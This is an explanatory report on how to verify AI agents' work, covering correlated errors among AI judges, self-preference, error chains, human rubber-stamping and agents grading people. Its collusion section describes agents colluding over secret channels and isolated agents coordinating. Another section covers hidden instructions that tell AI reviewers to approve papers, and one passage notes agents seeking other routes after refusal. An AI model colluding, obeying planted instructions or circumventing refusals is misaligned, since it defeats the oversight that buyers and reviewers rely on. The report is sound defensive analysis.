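The verifiers in TeamBench accepted 49 per cent of the faulty work they judged. If the buyer's checking agent is no better, she could hire three agents and accept a report only when all three approve it. How much this protects her depends on whether the agents make their mistakes on the same reports.

### What extra verifiers add

Errors are independent if one agent's missing a fault tells you nothing about whether the others will miss it too. The chance that all three accept a faulty report is then

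0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.12,

so about 12 per cent of faulty reports get through.

Now let the agents give one common verdict on 60 per cent of faulty reports, perhaps because they all take an old damp mark for a shadow, and judge independently on the other 40 per cent. Each agent still accepts 49 per cent of the faulty reports in both groups. The share that gets through is

0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.49³ ≈ 0.34.

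No single agent has become less accurate, but nearly three times as many faulty reports pass. In general, if n verifiers each accept a share a of faulty work and give a common verdict on a share s of it, the share that they all accept is

s × a + (1 − s) × aⁿ.

Adding verifiers reduces only the second term.

| Verifiers who must all approve | Faulty reports accepted if errors are independent | Faulty reports accepted with a common verdict on 60% |
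|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 24% | 39% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% |
| 5 | 3% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% |

In this model, s is also the correlation between any two agents' errors on faulty reports, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The assumed 60 per cent can therefore be compared with measurements.

When acceptance must be unanimous, any one verifier can block a sound report. TeamBench's verifiers rejected 6.6 per cent of sound work. Three independent verifiers with that rate would together reject about 19 per cent, and three that shared a single verdict on 60 per cent of reports would reject about 11 per cent. A majority vote would avoid most of these rejections, but it would catch barely more faults than a single verifier. If three independent verifiers each accept 49 per cent of faulty reports, a majority of them would still accept 48.5 per cent.

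The same problem arose decades ago in software engineering, where some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and using the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

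### How often language models share mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers use much of the same text and similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

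Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference. After allowing for the models' accuracy and other features, it added about 2 percentage points to the agreement in the first set and 7 in the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers coincided.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a study of 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Its measure of similarity removes agreement due to accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so only agreement beyond that level suggests shared mistakes. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

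Answering questions isn't the same as judging work, but later studies found correlated errors there as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. He summarised the result with a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

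where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, nine judges carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. However many judges somebody adds, the number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02 per cent of such cases. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset, and removing any one of six particular judges improved the panel's accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

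Kohli's judges included several older models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones by having them pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Anyone can download and run the small open models in the table.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
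| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges, each 92 per cent accurate, would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent, so the second and third judges added very little. Their correlation of 0.56 is close to the 0.6 in the flat example. The 0.56 comes from a different task and from only a few dozen errors per judge, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68.

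Correlated votes can also mislead a buyer comparing two reporting agents. If ten judges each assess 100 pairs of reports, she has 1,000 votes but far fewer independent ones. When Hossain and colleagues treated all votes as independent, up to 28 per cent of their comparisons showed a statistically significant winner but were no longer significant once they allowed for the judges' shared errors.

### Judging work that resembles their own

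A verifier can also share errors with the worker it checks. A model that makes a mistake as a worker may miss the same mistake as a verifier, or may favour work like its own for reasons unrelated to the mistake. Researchers call this *self-preference*.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for self-preference on a task where personal taste should play no part. They asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Eight of the twelve wrongly passed their own failing code significantly more often than failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 judged about 97 per cent of tests correctly overall. In a separate experiment on following instructions, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced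 self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Such results do not show that a model recognises and favours its own work, because a hard question may leave the judge unsure, so that it often chooses a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answers 39 per cent of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it favoured another model's. Across four earlier experiments, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

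Evidence is mixed on whether hiding the author's name reduces self-preference, as it should if recognition matters most. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections instead of written text, in a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the source of each selection was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, even if the label was false. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the author removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. A medical answer reflects its author's beliefs about medicine, so a judge with the same beliefs will tend to approve of it even when the author is hidden.

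Switching to another company's model may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

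The layout of a conversation can make a verifier more lenient too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to check risky actions and incorrect code. The models reported fewer problems when the work appeared as their own previous turn than when a user presented the same work in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had produced the work did not have this effect. If the buyer has to use one model to do the work and check it, she should at least start the check in a new conversation.

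### Which differences help most

No experiment has directly compared using models from different developers, giving verifiers different evidence and adding a human verifier, but separate results favour the last two. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models' errors correlated at 0.42 on average when the models came from different companies and at 0.40 when they came from the same one. Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but largely by sacrificing accuracy. The mixed panel in the table had the highest number of effective votes but did worse than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel did better (71 against 68 per cent) on a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, on which frontier models were much less accurate. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, notes that a reviewer's ability matters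 as much as its independence.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tried adding a different kind of evidence. Seven models judged 3,241 pieces of code by reading them, and their majority was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Whenever the vote split four to three, Shu replaced one vote on the majority side with the result of running a few tests. Accuracy rose to 85.6 per cent. In one case, four models had rejected an unfamiliar but correct formula, and the test result reversed the decision.

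Replacing one vote did not measurably change the panel's number of effective votes, so the gain did not come from lower overall correlation. The gain was also limited, because replacing one vote cannot overturn a majority of five to two or more, and 370 of the panel's 569 errors had margins that wide. Following the tests alone would have been right 87.6 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the tests, because they were a sample of those that defined the correct verdict and so could never reject sound code. Even so, it would be a mistake to count a damp meter reading as just one vote against six agents who have only looked at the photograph.

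Another verifier helps only if its evidence comes from a separate source. If three checking agents all rely on the same faulty floor plan, their agreement reflects one mistake. Kurni (2026) describes this danger in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that results from AI systems that do science are easiest to trust when a proof checker, a program or a physical experiment decides whether a claim is correct. By contrast, the developers of a chemistry agent reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

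A human verifier may lower the correlation most. Kohli estimates that panels of people contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for his models, which implies a correlation below 0.2 instead of 0.33 to 0.39. But he drew individual answers from a pool as if the people were interchangeable, and did not track any one person's errors across questions. He also used the same people's majority view as the correct answer. He did not test panels that mix people with models, so his data don't show how often a person would catch what the models miss.

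The buyer can measure how often her agents miss the same faults by testing them on a few dozen old reports whose faults she knows. If they usually miss the same ones, she should spend the price of the third agent on a second visit to the flat.

### Faults that accumulate along a chain

A panel examines one piece of work several times, whereas each link in a delegation chain also adds work of its own. The inspector takes the readings, the reporting agent interprets them, and another agent might use the report to suggest an offer. If each of these three links adds an undetected fault 5 per cent of the time, and the faults are independent, the share of faulty deliveries is

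1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent.

With ten links, 40 per cent of deliveries would be faulty. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for chains of agents under attack and calls it a coarse upper bound, because later agents sometimes correct earlier errors. Correlation between failures raises a panel's error rate but lowers the share of faulty deliveries from a chain. If all three links fail on the same difficult flats, only 5 per cent of deliveries are faulty, but each faulty delivery contains three faults.

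*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even frontier models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content by the end. The errors were infrequent but severe, and they accumulated without warning to the user. Giving the models tools did not solve the problem.

A fault may become visible far from where it began. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median gap was five recorded steps. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one group of runs, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to cause a visible problem, compared with 5 for invented facts. If the reporting agent misreads a damp meter, the error could therefore show up only as an odd figure in the suggested offer, long after anyone has looked at the meter.

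Tomašev and colleagues propose building *cognitive friction* into agents, so that they stop to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. They have not measured how many faults this would prevent. An agent that questions everything would also use up most of the time that delegation saves.

### When an approval influences the next verifier

Verifiers who work in sequence often see what the previous one decided, which can turn several checks into one. In TeamBench, one approval raised the chance that a submission was sound from 28 to 43 per cent. At the same error rates, a second independent approval would raise it to 59 per cent, and a third to 73 per cent. If the second and third verifiers copy the first, the chance stays at 43 per cent.

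Telling a verifier to ignore an earlier verdict does little to stop that verdict from influencing it. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of agents that monitor cryptocurrency transactions, reviews experiments in which a number in the prompt shifted models' answers towards it. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to disregard the number removed the effect. The study therefore has the judge reach a verdict before it sees the existing score.

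A second check by a different model is still not independent if that model can see the first answer. *Transect* (2026), which describes software for analysing agents' runs, makes this point about its own verifier. The buyer's second checking agent should get the specification, the photographs and the readings, but not the first agent's verdict or reasons. She can show it the first verdict afterwards and ask it to explain any disagreement, keeping both original verdicts on file.

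### Collusion

Collusion, unlike shared errors, requires coordination. It is more likely when the agents interact repeatedly, can communicate or signal to each other, and share an interest in the bad result.

Verifiers gain more from staying silent about each other when they expect to work together again. Suppose the seller's side offers the operators of the reporting agent and the checking agent b each for every damp flat they pass, while the buyer offers a reward R to whichever operator exposes the other. If δ is the chance that the two will work together again after each job, silence is worth b / (1 − δ) on average and exposure is worth R. With b = 20 and R = 100, exposure pays better if they meet only once. If δ is 0.9, silence is worth 200, so it pays better than exposure. The buyer can lower δ and make her reward effective again by assigning a new checking agent at random for each report.

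Audits have found that language-model agents sometimes coordinate in this way, though their plans don't reliably predict what they do. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of agents working on joint tasks, found that most of the models tested tended to collude when researchers gave some agents a secret channel. But the agents often planned in their messages to collude and then did not act on the plan. Conversely, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models setting prices in a simulated market arrived at prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Searching agents' messages for conspiracies would therefore raise false alarms in the first case and miss the collusion in the second.

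Keeping agents apart does not always prevent them from coordinating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how supposedly isolated agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

The buyer cannot tell collusion from shared error by the verdicts alone. If the reporting agent and the checking agent both pass 30 of 40 damp flats, the record looks the same whether somebody paid them or they both misread the photographs. She needs to change the circumstances and see whether the verdicts change. For example, she could submit the same photographs under another seller's name, or pair the checking agent with a reporting agent it has never worked with. A shared error should persist because the photographs are the same, whereas collusion should weaken when the agents lose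 their partner or their reason to cooperate.

The test is imperfect. Colluding agents might recognise it, or wrongly pass only a few flats where the seller has most to gain, so that their overall error rates look normal. Two copies of one model might also act in a coordinated way simply because they reason alike. In every case, the buyer should first stop treating the two approvals as separate evidence. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a larger stake may deter an operator from taking bribes but won't improve a model's ability to recognise damp.

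### Work that addresses its verifier

A language model receives both its instructions and the work it is judging as text, and it may confuse the two. Someone submitting work can exploit this by including instructions to the verifier. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to assess them favourably.

The text does not have to be an order. *Who Makes the Decision?* cites research showing that models defer to material that looks authoritative, and that one misleading signal can reverse correct answers in several models. A sentence in the inspection report claiming that a senior surveyor has already approved the walls might therefore influence a verifier that would refuse a direct command. Whoever wrote that sentence could deliberately cause the same error in all three of the buyer's agents at once.

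Several designs limit the harm, and the most reliable keep the submitted text away from the decision. An ordinary program can take the damp readings from fixed fields, compare them with the limits in the specification and ignore any comments. The checking agent then receives the numbers and photographs it needs, but not the inspector's remarks about how good his work is. A verifier that has to read free text should have no power to release payments, change the specification or contact the other verifiers. It can fill in a fixed form with a verdict and a pointer to the evidence for each requirement, and another program then checks the form against the original files.

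These restrictions do not stop a verifier from wrongly approving the report, so they achieve little if approval automatically releases the fee. Removing the comments does not remove every message either, because photographs can also contain writing. The safest rule is to hold any report containing a passage that tries to instruct or flatter the verifier, and to have someone check the damp readings against the wall before paying the inspector.

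## People as verifiers, and people whose work is verified by machines

When AI verifiers make the same mistakes, having a person check the work can help, but only if the person examines it. The buyer's agents might send her thirty approval requests in a working day, and she could approve them all in a few minutes without opening a photograph.

### People who approve agents' work

Kim and colleagues put people into the roles of their TeamBench agents. In some sessions, one person did a whole task alone. In others, a person acted as verifier for two agents that planned and carried out the work. In the rest, three people worked as a team, one in each role. Eighteen people completed 40 sessions on 21 tasks, and some took part in more than one kind of session.

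| | One person alone | One person with two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median length | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions in which the verifier approved the work | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Sessions in which the work passed every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |

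People working alone explored the task themselves. Most of those paired with agents approved the result almost at once. The human teams spent much of their time passing on information that only one member could see. Their verifiers approved all 11 submissions, although none passed every check. Few team members noticed the problem. Of 32 responses about what had most affected the outcome, 17 mentioned time pressure, 14 missing information and only 4 missed verification. The number of full passes is probably too low, because the researchers could not fully recreate the software that one of the tests needed.

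Forty sessions can show that quick approval happens, but not how common it is or whether working with agents causes it. The 17 sessions with agents came from only ten people. Participants chose their own tasks and roles, and the people with agents shared no tasks with the other two groups on the study's main list. Checking finished work also takes less time than doing it. The study's plan excludes sessions with agents under five minutes long from comparisons of outcomes, which removes at least nine of the 17.

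A much larger experiment had a similar result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. The agent asked testers to approve commands before it ran them, and in each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than with their own files.

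People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When asked to approve each action separately, they allowed 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. The two experiments used different tasks and kinds of bad action, so neither figure is a general error rate for people.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

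Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before somebody merges it into the program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The main estimate of AI's own effect is lower, at about 1.5 times, because some of the increase was a company-wide trend.

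The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

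Reviewers seem to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, but spread it over more work. If each reviewer had written the same number of commented reviews, the share of pull requests receiving one would have fallen to 39 × 1.5 / 3.1, or about 19 per cent, close to the actual 21 per cent. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approving twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those pull requests carefully before approving them, but the records cannot show this.

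Evidence from software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. For people the paper classed as operators of agent fleets, however, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The rate fell less, to 40 per cent, when the analysis followed only projects that stayed active.

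*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than people's pull requests. A study by He and colleagues found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-written changes than on similar changes by the same author. People may therefore be examining some of the agents' work closely while letting much of the rest through.

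### What a flat revert rate shows

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because somebody has found a problem with it. As human review decreased at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and the share that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. This is good evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse in ways people soon noticed.

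The revert rate is weak evidence about the quality of review, because somebody has to find a fault before reverting it. Suppose 5 per cent of merged changes are faulty and developers find and revert 40 per cent of those, giving a revert rate of 2 per cent. If lighter review doubled the share of faulty changes to 10 per cent, and developers who no longer read the code found and reverted only 20 per cent of them, the revert rate would still be 2 per cent. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. The merge rate is even less informative, since a reviewer who approved everything would produce a rate of 100 per cent.

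He and colleagues looked for hidden repairs by counting later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these developers seem mainly to have been busier. The researchers had no data on which code caused the fault behind each fix, on incidents, or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

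Another possible explanation for the flat revert rate, and a less worrying one, is that many of the missing reviews would have caught few problems. Experts could find out which explanation is right by carefully reviewing a random sample of changes merged before and after the increase.

### How much one person can review

The limit on human review is a matter of simple arithmetic:

share properly reviewed = 60 / (items per hour × minutes per proper review)

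Suppose an employee of the company that runs the reporting agent has to approve its reports. Twelve arrive each hour, and a proper review takes 20 minutes, so she can review three of them, or 25 per cent. If she approves the other nine unread and catches 80 per cent of the faulty reports among those she reviews, the share of all faulty reports that gets through is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 80 per cent. If the agent doubles its output, that share rises to 90 per cent.

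Managers have long faced a similar limit on how many workers they can manage effectively, which organisation theorists call the *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to depend on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost.

### Why people stop looking

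The sum assumes that the employee stays equally alert all day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models attention as a budget that each request draws down, so a system that asks for approval three hundred times can produce a worse result than one that asks five times. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured within sessions.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This creates a further risk when software learns from past approvals which actions to allow, because it may treat approvals given out of tiredness as real consent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* of the same problem in training, where an agent rewarded whenever users approve its work may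 learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

People also lose skills they don't use. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the *irony of automation* in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. An employee who has approved reports for three years without inspecting a flat may no longer notice that a damp reading is implausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skill and critical thinking among people who use AI, but measured neither themselves. One of those studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which does not show that they became worse at reviewing.

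A reviewer may also be responsible for a result without being able to control it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and finds that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 cases. These requests showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. One command looked like a routine installation, but approving it allowed any instructions hidden in the installation file to run. Refusing may not give the user control either, since agents often look for another way to reach their goal. The buyer would have the same problem if her agent asked her to "approve inspection package 3" and held her to the answer.

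### What might keep review meaningful

Reviewing the riskiest work first catches more faulty work in the same time. Suppose that old buildings account for a fifth of the reports but 60 per cent of the faulty ones. The employee who can review a quarter of all reports could review every report on an old building and one in sixteen of the others. She would then see 62.5 per cent of the faulty reports and catch half of all faulty reports, compared with a fifth if she chose reports at random.

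Programmers already seem to do something similar. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some work without review, nobody reviewed 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests, 41 per cent of their reorganisations of existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. The rates for people's changes varied little by type, from roughly 8 to 14 per cent. These figures do not show that programmers judged the risks correctly. Leaving changes to tests unreviewed seems particularly risky, because later checks rely on the tests and those that agents write often miss the agents' own mistakes.

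People may not be good at setting the rules for this in advance. In the experiment on permission policies, participants who wrote their own rules about which actions an agent could take blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. Only 16 people in that comparison wrote rules, so the true difference could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. The result still suggests that the buyer should test her rules on a few past requests before relying on them.

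Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the agent's, or to explain what an approval assumes. Both should make it harder to approve without thinking, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work with agents. Reviewers can also give the same rote answer, such as "looks fine", every time. It would be harder to fake an answer to a specific question, such as which photograph shows the highest damp reading, though a reviewer could ask a chatbot.

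Even a few planted faults can help show whether a reviewer is paying attention, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of faults has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing three in a row (0.2³), compared with about 61 per cent for one who catches 15 per cent (0.85³). After three misses, an employer could give the reviewer a break or a different task. The experiment did not test whether people become more careful when they know about planted faults. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that an employer may reuse the results to judge performance.

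One proposal for preserving reviewers' skill is to have them regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks. The proposal includes no measurement of how much practice is enough, but the time required is easier to estimate. If writing a report by hand takes two hours and a proper review takes 20 minutes, one handwritten report a week takes as long as six reviews. That is 5 per cent of a reviewer's 40-hour week. The practice might be worth the time if it helped her catch more faults during the other 95 per cent.

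This friction could make the problem worse, because a person who turns off permission requests after many harmless ones won't be asked about a dangerous one. In the study of agents and files, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about commands.

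The objection is strongest against frequent, trivial requests. Anthropic's users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. The difference suggests that people still pay attention when a decision seems worth making, although plans may just contain more to disagree with. Fewer requests do not necessarily mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

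### When the person hands the check to AI

An overloaded reviewer can also paste the report into a chatbot and pass on its verdict as her own. The best evidence of how common this is comes from online platforms that pay people for small tasks, although it concerns answers to questions rather than verification. In an early study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on one such platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, had used a language model to summarise texts.

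In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that the rate of AI use now depends heavily on the crowdwork platform. They gave people a five-minute survey about privacy and drones, and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use by 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk, counting people who used it only to polish an answer. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers had no independent proof of who had used AI. They collected the answers in July and August 2025, before agents that can operate a browser were widely available, so current rates may be different.

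Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where the researchers found no suspected AI use afterwards. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered answer quality. Simple attention checks, such as "choose *disagree* for the next question", no longer show that a person is answering, because language models pass them easily.

A disguised AI check removes the independence that the human check was supposed to add. Suppose the buyer's checking agent accepts 49 per cent of faulty reports, and a person judging independently would accept 30 per cent. Together they would accept 0.49 × 0.30, or about 15 per cent. If 40 per cent of the people she hires use a model that always agrees with her checking agent, the figure rises to

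0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.15 ≈ 29 per cent.

She would have paid for human judgement every time and received it in three cases out of five.

The same thing happens if she lets her personal twin approve the report and the record lists her as the approver. The seller and the inspector would think she had looked at the photographs. The attestation should show that her twin approved the report under her authority, and identify the version of the twin.

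A tired reviewer who uses a good AI tool might give better verdicts than one who doesn't, since Anthropic's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did. But the buyer has to know about the tool to judge how much a second approval adds.

### When an agent grades a person

An agent gives the inspector his job, decides whether his photographs are good enough and releases his fee. Software has managed people in similar ways for years. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems in ride-hailing and logistics that assign and order tasks, set performance targets and enforce rules of conduct. They cite growing research linking these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks, and they conclude that delegation from AI to people does not yet take workers' welfare into account. That evidence comes from firms' management software and may not fully apply to newer platforms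 where agents hire people, but some of the causes could well be the same. An agent can send instructions at any hour and demand film of every room without considering how long filming takes.

Figures are hard to find on how often agents wrongly reject people's work, how often workers appeal and how many appeals succeed. The closest measurements come from agents that judge other software's work. TeamBench's verifiers rejected 6.6 per cent of sound submissions, and the verifier in the retail tasks rejected 17 per cent. If the inspector does ten jobs a week for 50 each and spends 30 on each, he should make 200 in profit. He would lose an average of 33 of that at a false rejection rate of 6.6 per cent, and 85 at 17 per cent.

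One wrong rejection can also keep a worker from getting later jobs. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, recruited only people with an approval rate above 98 per cent. Under that rule, someone who has done 100 jobs can have at most one rejection. If verifiers wrongly rejected 2 per cent of sound work at random, about 60 per cent of honest workers with 100 jobs would have two or more rejections and be excluded. At a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent, about 9 per cent still would. A marketplace that uses such a threshold therefore needs a very accurate verifier or a good way to correct wrong rejections.

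An appeal may not be worth the inspector's time. Suppose he would need an hour, which he values at 20, to appeal for a fee of 50. Ignoring the effect on his record, he should appeal only if his chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the model that rejected his work also reviews the appeal, it may well repeat its mistake, so he has good reason not to appeal. The marketplace would then receive few appeals and might wrongly conclude that its verifier makes few errors.

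Sending appeals to a person is better, but the capacity limit applies here too. If an agent grades 500 jobs a day and rejects 10 per cent, and half of those workers appeal, a 15-minute hearing for each appeal takes more than six hours in total. A reviewer with only two hours will have to hurry or uphold most of the rejections unread. The marketplace should pay for enough time to hear the expected appeals and to check a random sample of unappealed rejections, which would reveal errors that workers did not think worth contesting.

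Xu and Malkin paid every participant, including those they suspected of using AI, and could still take their suspicions into account when they analysed the answers. A marketplace could likewise pay for work when the evidence against it is uncertain, and have a second person review it before the buyer relies on it.

The inspector also needs to know which requirement his report failed, so that he can explain an apparent gap, such as a window behind a wardrobe. If the person who hears the appeal accepts his explanation, the marketplace should pay his fee and remove the rejection from his record.

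## Test environments and working marketplaces

AI agents can already hire people for physical jobs like the flat inspection through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Researchers have also built markets where agents trade on behalf of people, and offices whose agents keep secrets from one another. These environments reveal problems that a test of one verifier misses, such as a requester who never replies to a worker.

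### A marketplace where agents hire people

A requester on RentAHuman posts a task with a budget, a location and the proof of completion it wants. People apply, and the requester or its agent chooses one. The platform holds the payment in *escrow* until the requester approves the work. The worker sends the proof, and the requester compares it with the task and releases the money. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first tasks, including collecting a parcel and holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100.

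The requester therefore both delegates the task and verifies the result. An inspector hired this way would see the listing but might not know why anyone wanted the inspection or whether a person would ever look at his photographs.

The company's figures suggest a busier market than independent researchers found. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 postings that the site's public interface returned on 20 February 2026. At about that time, the company reported 539,000 registered workers, or roughly 1,800 for each posting. Some postings were for hundreds of people, but even with 12,049 places in total, there were about 45 registered workers for each place.

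| Subject | The company's claim | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | More than 787,000 profiles, by its latest count | Neither independent study counted active workers |
| Amount of work | "12,049 total bounties" in February 2026 | 303 postings, whose places add up to exactly 12,049 |
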